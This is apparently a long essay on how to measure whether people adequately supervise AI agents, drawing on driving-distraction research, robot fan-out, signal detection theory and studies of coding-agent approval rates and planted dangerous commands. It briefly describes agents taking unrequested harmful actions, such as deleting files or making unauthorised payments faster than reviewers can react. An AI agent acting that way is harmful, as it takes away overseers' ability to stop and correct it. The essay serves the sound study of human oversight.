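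Responses that slow gradually during a task could reflect either boredom or drained attention, since both can build up over time. Responses that are slow from the start could mean that watching the machine is demanding in itself, or that boredom set in quickly. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017) looked for underload in 20 people who drove a simulator for only five minutes at a time. The participants listened for an unusual tone among identical ones, and their brains responded less strongly to the tones when the automation was on. They also rated automated driving as less demanding.

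Solís-Marcos and colleagues linked the weaker brain response to underload. But in their review, Vasta and Biondi treat a weaker response to such tones as a sign that people have less attention to spare, which would suggest a higher load. Brain recordings can therefore be ambiguous in the same way as the DRT.

**Alpha power** seems to detect pronounced drowsiness but not small changes in attention. In the practice study, Strayer and colleagues found that it was about four times as high when people rested with their eyes closed as when they drove, but did not differ between manual and automated driving. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, it rose after 40 minutes of automated driving, when DRT responses also slowed. Researchers disagree on how to interpret it. Vasta and Biondi associate higher alpha power with a higher workload and cite McDonnell and colleagues' study in support, although that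 study treats higher alpha power as a sign of less visual engagement.

Mental effort should make an overloaded supervisor's pupils wider than a bored one's. Zhao, Ma and colleagues measured the pupils of 58 student drivers who took phone calls during an hour in a simulator (*Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode*, 2022). Early in the drive, pupils were smaller with automation than without it, but the difference lasted 10 minutes in the left eye and 20 in the right. A person's two pupils normally change size together, so this discrepancy suggests that the measurement was noisy. Pupils also respond to light, so their size would be harder to interpret in a supervisor who looks back and forth between bright and dark screens.

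Self-reported ratings of general workload have given mixed results. Vasta and Biondi found that people rated manual driving as clearly harder than automated driving when they also had a secondary task (a difference of 0.58), but not without one. Questions about engagement may be more useful because they ask about boredom more directly. *Underload on the Road* describes a study of 184 people whose engagement fell during a simulated drive, and fell further if they used automation. But people usually answer such questions afterwards, from memory, as the programming students did with their ratings.

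*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) gave 27 people a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed in a driving simulator. With the automation on, people were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them later. By contrast, earlier research found that drivers talking on a phone looked at billboards as often as usual but remembered fewer of them. This is good evidence that the automation left people with spare attention, at least in a 10-minute drive on an easy road. But a surprise test works only once per person, so it cannot track a supervisor's attention through a shift.

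Adding a small task is the most direct way to tell, because it changes the person's workload so that the effect can be observed. A little extra work should speed up a bored supervisor's DRT responses and slow down an overloaded one's. NC State's researchers found part of this pattern. Their prompts helped drivers who had only the car to watch, but made almost no difference to drivers already busy with a demanding mental task.

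The choice of task matters, since Mishler and Chen found that an unrelated task helped but a driving-related one did not. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which phone conversations failed to counteract the fatigue of automated driving. Both experiments on added tasks measured how well people detected hazards or took over the car, so we can only infer that DRT responses would change in the same way.

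If they did, a faster response would be more informative than a slower one. A grid operator who sped up when given a small extra task would almost certainly have had attention to spare. One who slowed down might be overloaded by the agent's plans or worn out from hours of watching, and the tester would have to give the operator a rest break to find out which.

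## How long can a supervisor look away from an AI agent?

Driving guidelines can set a limit in seconds because every driver has to watch the road, and a car at a given speed covers a known distance each second. No single limit would fit all AI agents, because how long a supervisor can look away depends on how soon a mistake becomes irreversible and how long it takes to understand and stop it. With some agents, a mistake would become irreversible before even a supervisor who never looks away could stop it.

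### What replaces the road

The equivalent of the road in a driving test depends on the person's role. For a programmer who consults a chatbot, it is the code, so time spent looking at the chatbot is time looking away. For a dedicated supervisor, it is the agent's display, and looking away means looking at anything else, such as a phone. In divided supervision, the person has to watch both the agent and their own work. If the grid operator looks at the agent's panel for ten seconds, that time would count as distraction when measured against the network display, but as part of the job when measured against the panel.

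The operator's panel shows the agent's planned actions, while the network display shows their effects. If the agent disconnects the wrong line, the first sign may be a rising load on the network display while the panel still shows the action as successful, so an operator who watches only the panel could miss the mistake.

Drivers face a milder version of this problem with their mirrors. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström (2020), in *On the Difference Between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, followed drivers on a Swedish motorway who did not know the study was about where they looked. The drivers spent a quarter of the time looking away from the road ahead. Much of this was necessary, because a driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror is inattentive even while watching the road. Kircher and colleagues therefore reject the idea that looking away is the same as being distracted.

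A long look can be a good sign in a supervisor. Nobody can judge a switching plan in 2 seconds, so an operator who approves one that quickly is more worrying than one who reads for 40 seconds. Applying the 2-second criterion to the panel would split that 40-second reading into 20 glances, and the operator would have to find the right line and recall the argument each time.

### Looking without seeing

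Eye trackers record where people look, but people don't always notice what they look at. Crash investigators use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for drivers who look towards an oncoming motorcycle at a junction and pull out in front of it anyway. The billboard research mentioned earlier found a similar gap between looking and noticing in drivers talking on a phone.

People can watch an AI agent and still miss what it is doing. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent work to catch its mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow. One person said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when they were watching for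 it and an eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive.

More text on the screen may not help. Pu and colleagues cite research by Fernandes and others in which long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and misjudge how well they had done. Pu's team instead built a side panel called Sidecar, which picks out decisions the agent has made without being asked and lets the user discuss them while the agent works. Sixteen people tried it while building a web application and generating a video. They switched away from the task less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported a higher mental workload. Part of the increase came from thinking harder about the task, which they welcomed, and part from working out what the panel's suggestions meant.

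Time spent looking at the agent is therefore a weak measure of supervision. A supervisor has to look at the screen to see a mistake there, but may look and still miss it.

### Counting what a driver needs to see

Some driving researchers have tried to replace a simple count of seconds with a record of whether drivers have looked where they needed to. An early step was AttenD, a program that uses an eye tracker to detect distraction, which Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher describe in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*. The driver has a budget of 2 seconds, which runs down during looks away from the traffic. It fills up again when the driver looks back, after a delay of 0.1 seconds for the eyes and mind to readjust. The first second of a look at a mirror or the speedometer doesn't reduce the budget. If the budget reaches zero, the program classifies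 the driver as distracted.

AttenD can catch patterns that the US guidelines allow, such as the earlier example of eight 1.5-second glances at a screen, 1.5 seconds apart. If the budget refills as fast as it empties, each return to the road restores only 1.4 seconds because of the delay. The budget therefore shrinks by a tenth of a second with each glance and return, and the sixth glance uses it up.

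Seven people drove a car fitted with AttenD for about a month. For the first ten days the program recorded distractions silently, and after that it made the seat vibrate. Drivers looked back at the road no faster with the vibration than without it. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that detecting a lapse of attention may not be enough to correct it.

AttenD still counts seconds, and it treats every brief look at a mirror as useful, whether or not the driver needed to check it. Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, who helped to develop the program, later proposed a more thorough change. *Minimum Required Attention* (Kircher and Ahlström, 2017) defines drivers as attentive if they take in enough information to keep a good enough picture of the situation, even if they are also doing something else. The definition specifies in advance what a driver has to look at, so it avoids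 calling drivers distracted in hindsight because they crashed.

For example, a driver joining a main road at a junction has to check that it is clear. The driver must check after the main road comes into view and before the car enters it. A driver who checks in time can also look at the radio.

This definition would suit the grid operator better than a limit on glances. Before the agent disconnects a line, the operator might need to check the load on the neighbouring lines, the voltage at both ends and whether a repair crew is at work nearby. The operator would have to make these checks after the plan appeared and before the agent acted. A tester could then see whether the operator had looked at each item in time. A long look at the panel would count against the operator only if it prevented one of these checks.

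The list is hard to draw up. Kircher and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum requirements for attentive driving are difficult to define, although traffic rules and road layouts supply many of them. An AI agent that can choose how to reach a goal may do something that nobody listed.

*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* combines the two approaches in AttenD2.0, which has several budgets instead of one and takes the situation into account. A control-room version could have one budget for the network display and another for the agent's panel. The panel's budget might run down quickly while the agent was operating switches, slowly while it was only gathering data, and not at all while it waited for permission. But someone would still have to decide how fast each budget runs down.

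### How uncertainty grows between looks

Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) offered an answer to this question for drivers in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*. They assumed that drivers attend to the road only intermittently, even when nothing distracts them. Between looks, a driver becomes less certain of the car's position and of what else might be on the road, and looks again when this uncertainty passes a threshold.

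They tested the idea with a visor that blocked the driver's view at intervals. In four experiments, on a highway and a racetrack, they varied either the speed of the car or the length of the blind periods. *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited* (Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2016) reports that an experienced driver could keep control with views of the road lasting only half a second. The paper also recalculates the highway results for one participant, J.W.S., who was presumably Senders. This driver could cover about 30 metres blind at any speed, which takes 2.2 seconds at 30 miles an hour but 1.1 seconds at 60.

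Kujala and colleagues explain this by assuming that uncertainty grows with events, such as a bend or a car ahead slowing down, and not with time as such. In their model, the longest time a driver will go without looking is

t = U/(D × V)

where U is the number of unseen events the driver will tolerate, D is the number of events per metre of road, and V is the speed in metres per second. If there is one event every 10 metres and the driver tolerates three, the driver will go 30 metres without looking.

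They then had 97 people drive on simulated Finnish roads, choosing their speed and when to look. The distance people drove blind varied with the difficulty of the road, while the time they drove blind varied less. This makes sense if people slow down where more is happening. Experienced drivers kept to their lane better than novices over similar blind distances, but did not choose to drive much farther blind.

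For an AI agent, the limit on looking away could be set in actions instead of metres. If the agent takes one action every 10 seconds, a supervisor willing to miss six actions can look away for a minute. If it takes one every second, they can look away for only 6 seconds. A limit in seconds would therefore be out of date as soon as a faster version of the agent arrived. A limit in actions would last longer, but opening a switch would have to count for more than reading a meter.

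The motorway study by Kircher and colleagues shows how much the limit can vary between people and situations. After the ordinary drives, the participants drove the same 14 kilometres three more times, wearing goggles that they could close with a finger switch. The researchers told them to close the goggles as often as they could without endangering anyone, and a safety driver sat beside them with a second set of controls. The 22 drivers whose data the researchers analysed closed the goggles 4,234 times. About a third of the blind periods lasted more than 2 seconds, and the longest lasted nearly 4. Blind periods were shorter when other traffic was close or the driver was moving into the fast lane. Differences between individuals accounted for 58% of the remaining variation, and two other participants never closed the goggles.

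These drivers went without seeing for longer than 2 seconds when the road was empty and for less when it was busy, so a fixed limit would have been too strict at some moments and too lax at others. But the results show how long people felt able to drive without seeing, which may be longer than is safe. The drivers also had nothing else to do while the goggles were closed, whereas a grid operator who looks away from an agent is usually thinking about something else and may lose track of the agent sooner.

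A deeper problem with moving the model from cars to agents is that it assumes people can predict what they cannot see. Chen and Milgram (2023), in *Testing Senders' Visual Occlusion Model*, point out that researchers have often made this assumption but seldom tested it. Drivers can plausibly make such predictions, because a car cannot jump sideways and they can see any error at the next look. An agent can abandon its plan between looks, and its supervisor may not find out about a mistake for weeks. Supervisors who hear of no mistakes will probably feel less uncertain and look less often, whether or not the agent is reliable.

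### How many robots can one person run?

Robot researchers have measured how long a robot can do useful work on its own. A robot's effectiveness tends to fall the longer it goes without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines a robot's neglect tolerance as the time until its effectiveness drops below an acceptable minimum.

Their example is a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. To measure its neglect tolerance, a researcher can put it in random places, give it random targets and time how long it keeps making progress. That time gets shorter as obstacles are added. It is longer for a slower robot, which takes longer to reach a tree, so a robot with a high neglect tolerance is not necessarily a good one.

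Two formulas turn this into a measure of attention. If N is the neglect tolerance and I is the time the user needs to deal with the robot on each visit, then

share of the user's time that one robot takes = I/(I + N)

number of robots one person can run = (I + N)/I

The second quantity is called fan-out. If an agent can work alone for 90 seconds and each visit from its supervisor lasts 30, the agent takes up a quarter of the supervisor's time, and the fan-out is four. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured neglect tolerance by giving people a secondary task, much as distraction researchers do. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic or a staged phone call as the secondary task, because people get more of it done when the robot needs less attention.

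Fan-out estimates are usually too high. Olsen and Goodrich themselves expected each visit to take longer as robots were added, because the user has to remember what every robot was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds another reason, which is that the usual formulas don't separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its user thinks it can. When the paper's new model separated the two, it showed that both of the most common older models overestimate fan-out. As users' estimates of the robots' abilities became less accurate, the number of robots they managed fell further below the theoretical maximum.

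No comparable measurements seem to exist for AI agents, but programmers' accounts suggest that a person can supervise only a few at once. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed mostly ran two to four agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* cites the software engineer Simon Willison, who had been sceptical about running several at once because how fast he could review their code would limit what he gained. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, reports Willison's later remark that running four agents at once leaves a person exhausted by 11 in the morning.

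Fan-out has a more serious limitation for safety. The robot in the field stops when it gets stuck, so neglecting it only wastes time. An AI agent with permission to act may keep going after it goes wrong, and may look productive as it does. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a harmless form of this in their robots, which could make rapid progress towards a target while heading into a dead end. Users who were watching often spotted the problem before the robot detected it.

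### Taking back control

A supervisor has to notice a mistake while there is still time to stop it. Some cars can drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else, and sound an alarm when the driver has to take over. Researchers measure the time from the alarm to the driver's response. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, drivers normally get at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts bringing itself to a stop.

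This is a poor guide to how long a supervisor needs, because the alarm alerts the driver to the problem and signals when to act. A supervisor who checks an agent without any prompt first has to notice that there is a problem, as does the driver of a partly automated car that fails without warning. The driver then has to brake or steer, whereas the grid operator may have to work out which switches the agent has already opened and whether stopping halfway would leave the network worse off.

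Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it, all before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. The time a supervisor needs to intervene therefore depends on the agent's design as well as on the supervisor. A supervisor who has just dealt with a difficult alarm may also need longer than one who was idle. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers' responses stayed slow for up to 27 seconds after a voice task.

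### When a check comes too late

These ideas let us estimate how often supervisors should check an agent. The unattended interval is the time between two checks. Suppose a mistake by the grid operator's agent becomes irreversible after 90 seconds, and the operator needs 30 seconds to understand and stop it. The operator must then start checking within 60 seconds of the mistake.

If the operator checks every 240 seconds and mistakes happen at random moments, a check comes in time for 60/240, or 25%, of them. Looking isn't always seeing, so suppose that a check reveals 70% of the mistakes there are to find. The operator then stops 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%. More generally, the share of mistakes that a check reaches in time is

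(time until irreversible − time to understand and stop)/(time between checks)

up to a maximum of 100%. The next table shows what happens if the operator checks more often and each check takes 30 seconds, whether or not anything is wrong.

| Time between the starts of checks | Mistakes reached in time | Mistakes stopped | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 s | 25% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
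| 120 s | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 60 s | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| 30 s | 100%, with two chances each | 70% to 91% | 100% |

An operator who checks often enough to see every mistake in time to stop it spends half of their working time watching, and still misses three in ten. Watching constantly would give them a second chance to catch each mistake. If the two chances were independent, the operator would stop 91% of mistakes, but someone who misunderstands a plan once will probably misunderstand it again 30 seconds later. Beyond a certain point, making mistakes easier to see therefore helps more than looking more often.

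The row for 120 seconds also shows why fan-out can mislead. A supervisor who runs four agents and gives each one 30 seconds in turn returns to each every 120 seconds. By the fan-out formula, this is full and efficient use of the supervisor's time. But if the agents' mistakes become irreversible after 90 seconds, half of those mistakes are too late to reverse when the supervisor returns.

The average interval between checks can hide long gaps. An operator who makes four quick checks 20 seconds apart and then leaves the agent alone for 15 minutes still checks once every 240 seconds on average. But these checks reach only 12.5% of mistakes in time, half as many as evenly spaced checks would, because they cover overlapping periods. The average time until a mistake becomes irreversible can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's mistakes become irreversible after 30 seconds and the other half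 after 150, for an average of 90. A check every 60 seconds would reach only half of the mistakes in time, because the faster ones leave no time to respond.

The formula also assumes that mistakes happen at random moments, which is doubtful. An agent may be most likely to go wrong when it moves from planning to acting or when the network changes unexpectedly, and the operator is busiest at those times. Checks would work better than the formula suggests if they were timed to the agent's riskiest steps, and worse if the operator fitted them into quiet moments.

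The operator's need to watch the network display also limits each look at the agent's panel. Suppose a voltage sag becomes dangerous after 25 seconds and the operator needs 10 seconds to respond. The operator can then look at the panel for no more than 15 seconds at a time, and has to split each 30-second check in two. After each half, the operator must look at the network long enough to take it in. If the agent also needs a check every minute, the schedule becomes very tight, and with two agents it may be impossible. More effort by the operator would not solve the problem, so the employer would need a second person, a slower agent or an alarm for the voltage.

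### Agents that act in seconds and agents that wait

The calculation shows that an agent can act too fast for any check to come in time. One interviewee told Pu and colleagues that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". If a five-second run does something irreversible and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to stop it, even constant watching won't prevent the damage.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents already produce steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. They list deleted files and unauthorised payments among the possible results, and either can happen quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents outpace the people reviewing them, and warns that it can begin well before anything visibly fails. Adding agents makes it happen sooner.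 Supervisors of such agents must put protections in place before the run, for example by denying the agent permission to delete anything or by giving it a copy of the data to work on.

Many agents can also prevent harm by stopping before a risky action and waiting for approval, whereas a car at 50 miles an hour keeps moving while its driver looks at the radio. Looking away from a paused agent causes delay instead of harm. In the invented example, an agent that paused before every irreversible step would give the operator time to examine all of its mistakes instead of 25% of them. The operator would stop 70% of the mistakes instead of 17.5%, while still checking only every 240 seconds. Pausing would not help with the other 30%, which the operator would look at but fail to recognise as mistakes.

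An agent that pauses at a random moment would wait 120 seconds on average for the operator's next check, so a job with ten pauses would take 20 minutes longer. An alert would shorten the wait but also interrupt the operator's other work. Fan-out suits agents of this kind, because neglecting them only delays the work. For agents that carry on without waiting, the unattended interval is the better guide.

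A button that immediately pauses the agent would also help with agents that do not wait. The operator could press it as soon as something looked wrong and investigate afterwards. If responding took 5 seconds instead of 30, checks every 240 seconds would come early enough to stop 35% of mistakes, up from 25%. People might also be more willing to pause the agent if they could easily undo the pause.

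Pausing isn't always safe, though. During the storm, the overloaded line keeps heating up while the agent waits for approval, and a switching sequence that stops halfway may leave customers without power. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions require a pause, and an action that looks reversible may not be. If the agent disconnects a line and the operator reconnects it a minute later, the extra load may already have tripped the line next to it. If the agent pauses before every action, the operator may get so many requests that they start approving them without reading.

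## Does a low attentional load mean good oversight?

A low load can mean that an agent's work is easy to check, or that the supervisor has stopped checking it. The driving measures cannot distinguish the two, because they come from a field in which attention to a device, such as a radio, is a distraction from the main task of driving. Checking the agent is the supervisor's main task, so a supervisor who gives it less attention may be doing less supervising.

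### Attention as a cost and attention as checking

Suppose two agents write switching plans for the grid operator. The first lists the lines it will open, the load it expects on the neighbouring lines and the readings it relied on. The second shows only the words "Plan ready" and an approve button. The second would probably do better on every driving measure because it gives the operator nothing to read or think about, but it also gives the operator nothing to check. An employer who chose agents by these scores would favour those that hide their work, and a developer could improve a score by deleting information from the screen.

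Some of the load that AI adds comes from checking its output. White and colleagues attribute part of the programming students' slowdown to this checking. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), software practitioners described going through AI-generated work line by line because they were accountable for it. "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI," one said. An employer who wants mistakes caught has little reason to eliminate that effort.

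The best argument for still caring about load is that much of an operator's effort has nothing to do with checking. Hunting for a line's number in a badly arranged table, or losing one's place whenever the agent asks a trivial question, uses up attention that checking needs. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) applies cognitive load theory to coding agents. The theory calls this wasted effort extraneous load, and the effort that goes into solving the problem and reflecting on it germane load. Extraneous load was associated with worse work among the finance professionals studied by Lepine and colleagues.

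Suppose the operator has 40 seconds for each plan and spends 25 finding the relevant readings and 15 judging the plan. A better layout cuts the search to 5 seconds. The operator could now judge for the same 15 seconds and finish in 20, or still take 40 and spend 35 of them judging. In the second case, the judging time more than doubles but the total time stays the same, and the DRT might show no improvement. A tester who looked only at load would then conclude that the new layout had achieved nothing.

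Load matters, but comparing the load of two agents is fair only if supervisors catch their mistakes equally often. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) suggest combining load and detection in one measure, the catch rate per unit of the operator's capacity. They intend it for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network and have not yet tested it on anyone. Used alone, the measure would favour shallow checks. A 5-second look that catches three mistakes in ten is far more efficient than a 60-second look that catches nine in ten, but few employers would prefer it in a control room. An employer would have to set a minimum catch rate before comparing efficiency.

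### Right 99% of the time

Even the catch rate needs careful interpretation. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. One supervisor approves everything. A second catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also blocks 5% of the 990 good ones.

| Supervisor | Harmful actions caught | Good actions blocked | Share approved | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
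| Checks carefully | 9 of 10 | about 50 | 94% | about 95% |

The supervisor who does nothing has the highest overall accuracy. About 85% of the careful supervisor's blocks are unnecessary, and colleagues waiting for the agent will notice those blocks long before they notice the harmful actions the supervisor prevented. The careful supervisor prevents nine more harmful actions but makes 50 wrong blocks, so the extra caution is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about five and a half times as much damage as a wrong block.

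Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two quantities, sensitivity and bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the standard version, each action looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor, who blocks any action above a threshold. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are for that supervisor. Bias is where the supervisor sets the threshold, with a lower threshold meaning they block more readily.

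If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions blocked, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For the careful supervisor, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64, so the sensitivity is about 2.9, which is high. The other supervisor's sensitivity is impossible to calculate. Someone who approves everything may be unable to recognise a harmful action, or may be an expert who has stopped looking.

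Better training or a clearer display could raise sensitivity, but a warning to "be more careful" may only lower the threshold, so that the supervisor blocks more good actions as well as more bad ones.

### Why people miss rare mistakes more often

The theory also explains why a conscientious person might miss most of an agent's mistakes. Suppose the careful supervisor keeps the same sensitivity but now wants to be right as often as possible. The best threshold, counted in standard deviations above the average good action, is then

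threshold = s/2 + ln(good actions per harmful action)/s

where s is the sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all actions are harmful, the logarithm is zero, the threshold is about 1.5 and the supervisor misses 7% of the harmful actions. If only 1 in 100 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 3.0. The supervisor then blocks only one good action in the whole thousand but misses 54% of the harmful ones, while being right 99.3% of the time. Nothing has happened to this person's eyesight, knowledge or alertness. Harmful actions have become rare, and a suspicious-looking action is now more likely to be a false alarm.

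Experiments on visual search have found an effect in this direction. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets appear in 1% of trials instead of 50%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards, and describes the effect as stubborn. Its remedy, probe trials, is related to planting mistakes on purpose. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that far fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

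As an AI agent improves, its remaining mistakes therefore become harder to catch. If the grid operator's agent goes from one bad plan in 20 to one in 1,000, the operator may miss a larger share of the bad plans, although the total number missed will probably still fall.

In theory, giving more weight to misses solves this. If missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a good one, the best threshold when 1 in 100 actions is harmful drops back to 1.5, the same as when half were harmful. The supervisor would then catch 93% of the harmful actions and wrongly block about 70 good ones. An employer who wants this has to accept those wrong blocks and say so.

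### Complacency and automation bias

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because people also treat machines differently from other sources of information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on two related problems. Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it seems reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with what a system recommends. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

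They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A grid operator in divided supervision is in this position. This strengthens the case for cutting needless load, since an operator with less of it would have less reason to neglect the agent. But experts were complacent as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome their complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

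Most of this research predates agents that explain themselves. Hallsworth suspects that language models make complacency worse, because their fluent and carefully hedged answers give the impression that something inside the model is already checking the work. This is plausible but speculative. The recent evidence on AI agents comes from usage logs, experiments and surveys, each with different weaknesses.

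### What the logs record

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, which used to ask permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

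We can judge oversight from an approval rate only if we know how many of the actions deserved approval. In the example of 1,000 actions, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%, the careful one 94% and the negligent one 100%. Many users may click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers, but the 97% approval rate does not show that they do.

A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are evidently capable of saying no. But they may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

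Catalan and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script for copying data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while planning the work. Once the agent was running, two looked around the room, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that". Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people from one company are too few to establish a pattern, and counting functions is a poor test of oversight because a supervisor can know that a script works without remembering its structure. Still, both sources suggest that people give more thought to an agent's plan than to how it is carried out, so an error partway through a sound plan could easily go unnoticed.

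Experience changes how people supervise. In its earlier study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

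The reading is reasonable, but less favorable ones are possible. Users have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that does not stop to ask. Some interruptions are also not oversight, since about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually engaged from the start. Most importantly, logs of approvals and interruptions do not record mistakes that nobody noticed.

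In a separate comparison, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where an automatic check replaces the user's approval. Harm rates come closer to measuring what oversight is meant to achieve. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

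### Experiments with planted mistakes

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. The drop could come from tiredness, habit, or the reasonable belief, after 50 harmless commands, that the next would be harmless too. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The DRT might detect tiredness, but it would probably miss habit, because someone who approves requests without reading them has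 plenty of attention left for the test's signals.

The figures come from a company explaining why it had changed its product, and the testers' own code was not at risk. Developers might be more careful with real projects, but that extra care seems unlikely to close a gap this large.

If the automatic check is that much better, an agent that demands almost no attention from its user could be the safer one, which seriously challenges the idea that supervisors' attention is valuable in itself. In the experiment, people refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, so adding a human approver would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But that safety comes from the check, and a low load on the user is not evidence that the check works. The catch rate alone is not enough evidence either, because a check that blocked everything would catch 100%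 of dangerous commands, and Anthropic gives no comparable false-alarm rate. Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch faults that are harder to see than a dangerous command. In the study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic test in two, and passed the test but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

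In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often it was the wrong kind to find the defect. One defect, for instance, made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it showed. They fixed the defect in 26 of the remaining 30 cases, and they fixed the other two defects by less direct routes.

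In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The sensor results are discouraging for anyone hoping to measure oversight with a driving test. Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing, but neither reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Across the whole group, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed the defect, but among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, their eyes came to rest more often when they fixed it. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it.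 When they found it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing. Some of the extra minutes must be a result of finding the defect, though, because people then had to repair it. The researchers did not use the DRT, so nobody knows whether it would have done better.

A visible failure may make people more attentive for a while. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it at most suggests that one correct task is enough to restore people's trust in an agent.

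Faults were common in this experiment. A third of the tasks had silent defects, and two-thirds had faults of some kind. Even so, people missed most of the silent defects. They would miss a larger share with a mature agent, whose faults would be rarer, because people are worse at detecting rare faults.

### Surveys of tired supervisors

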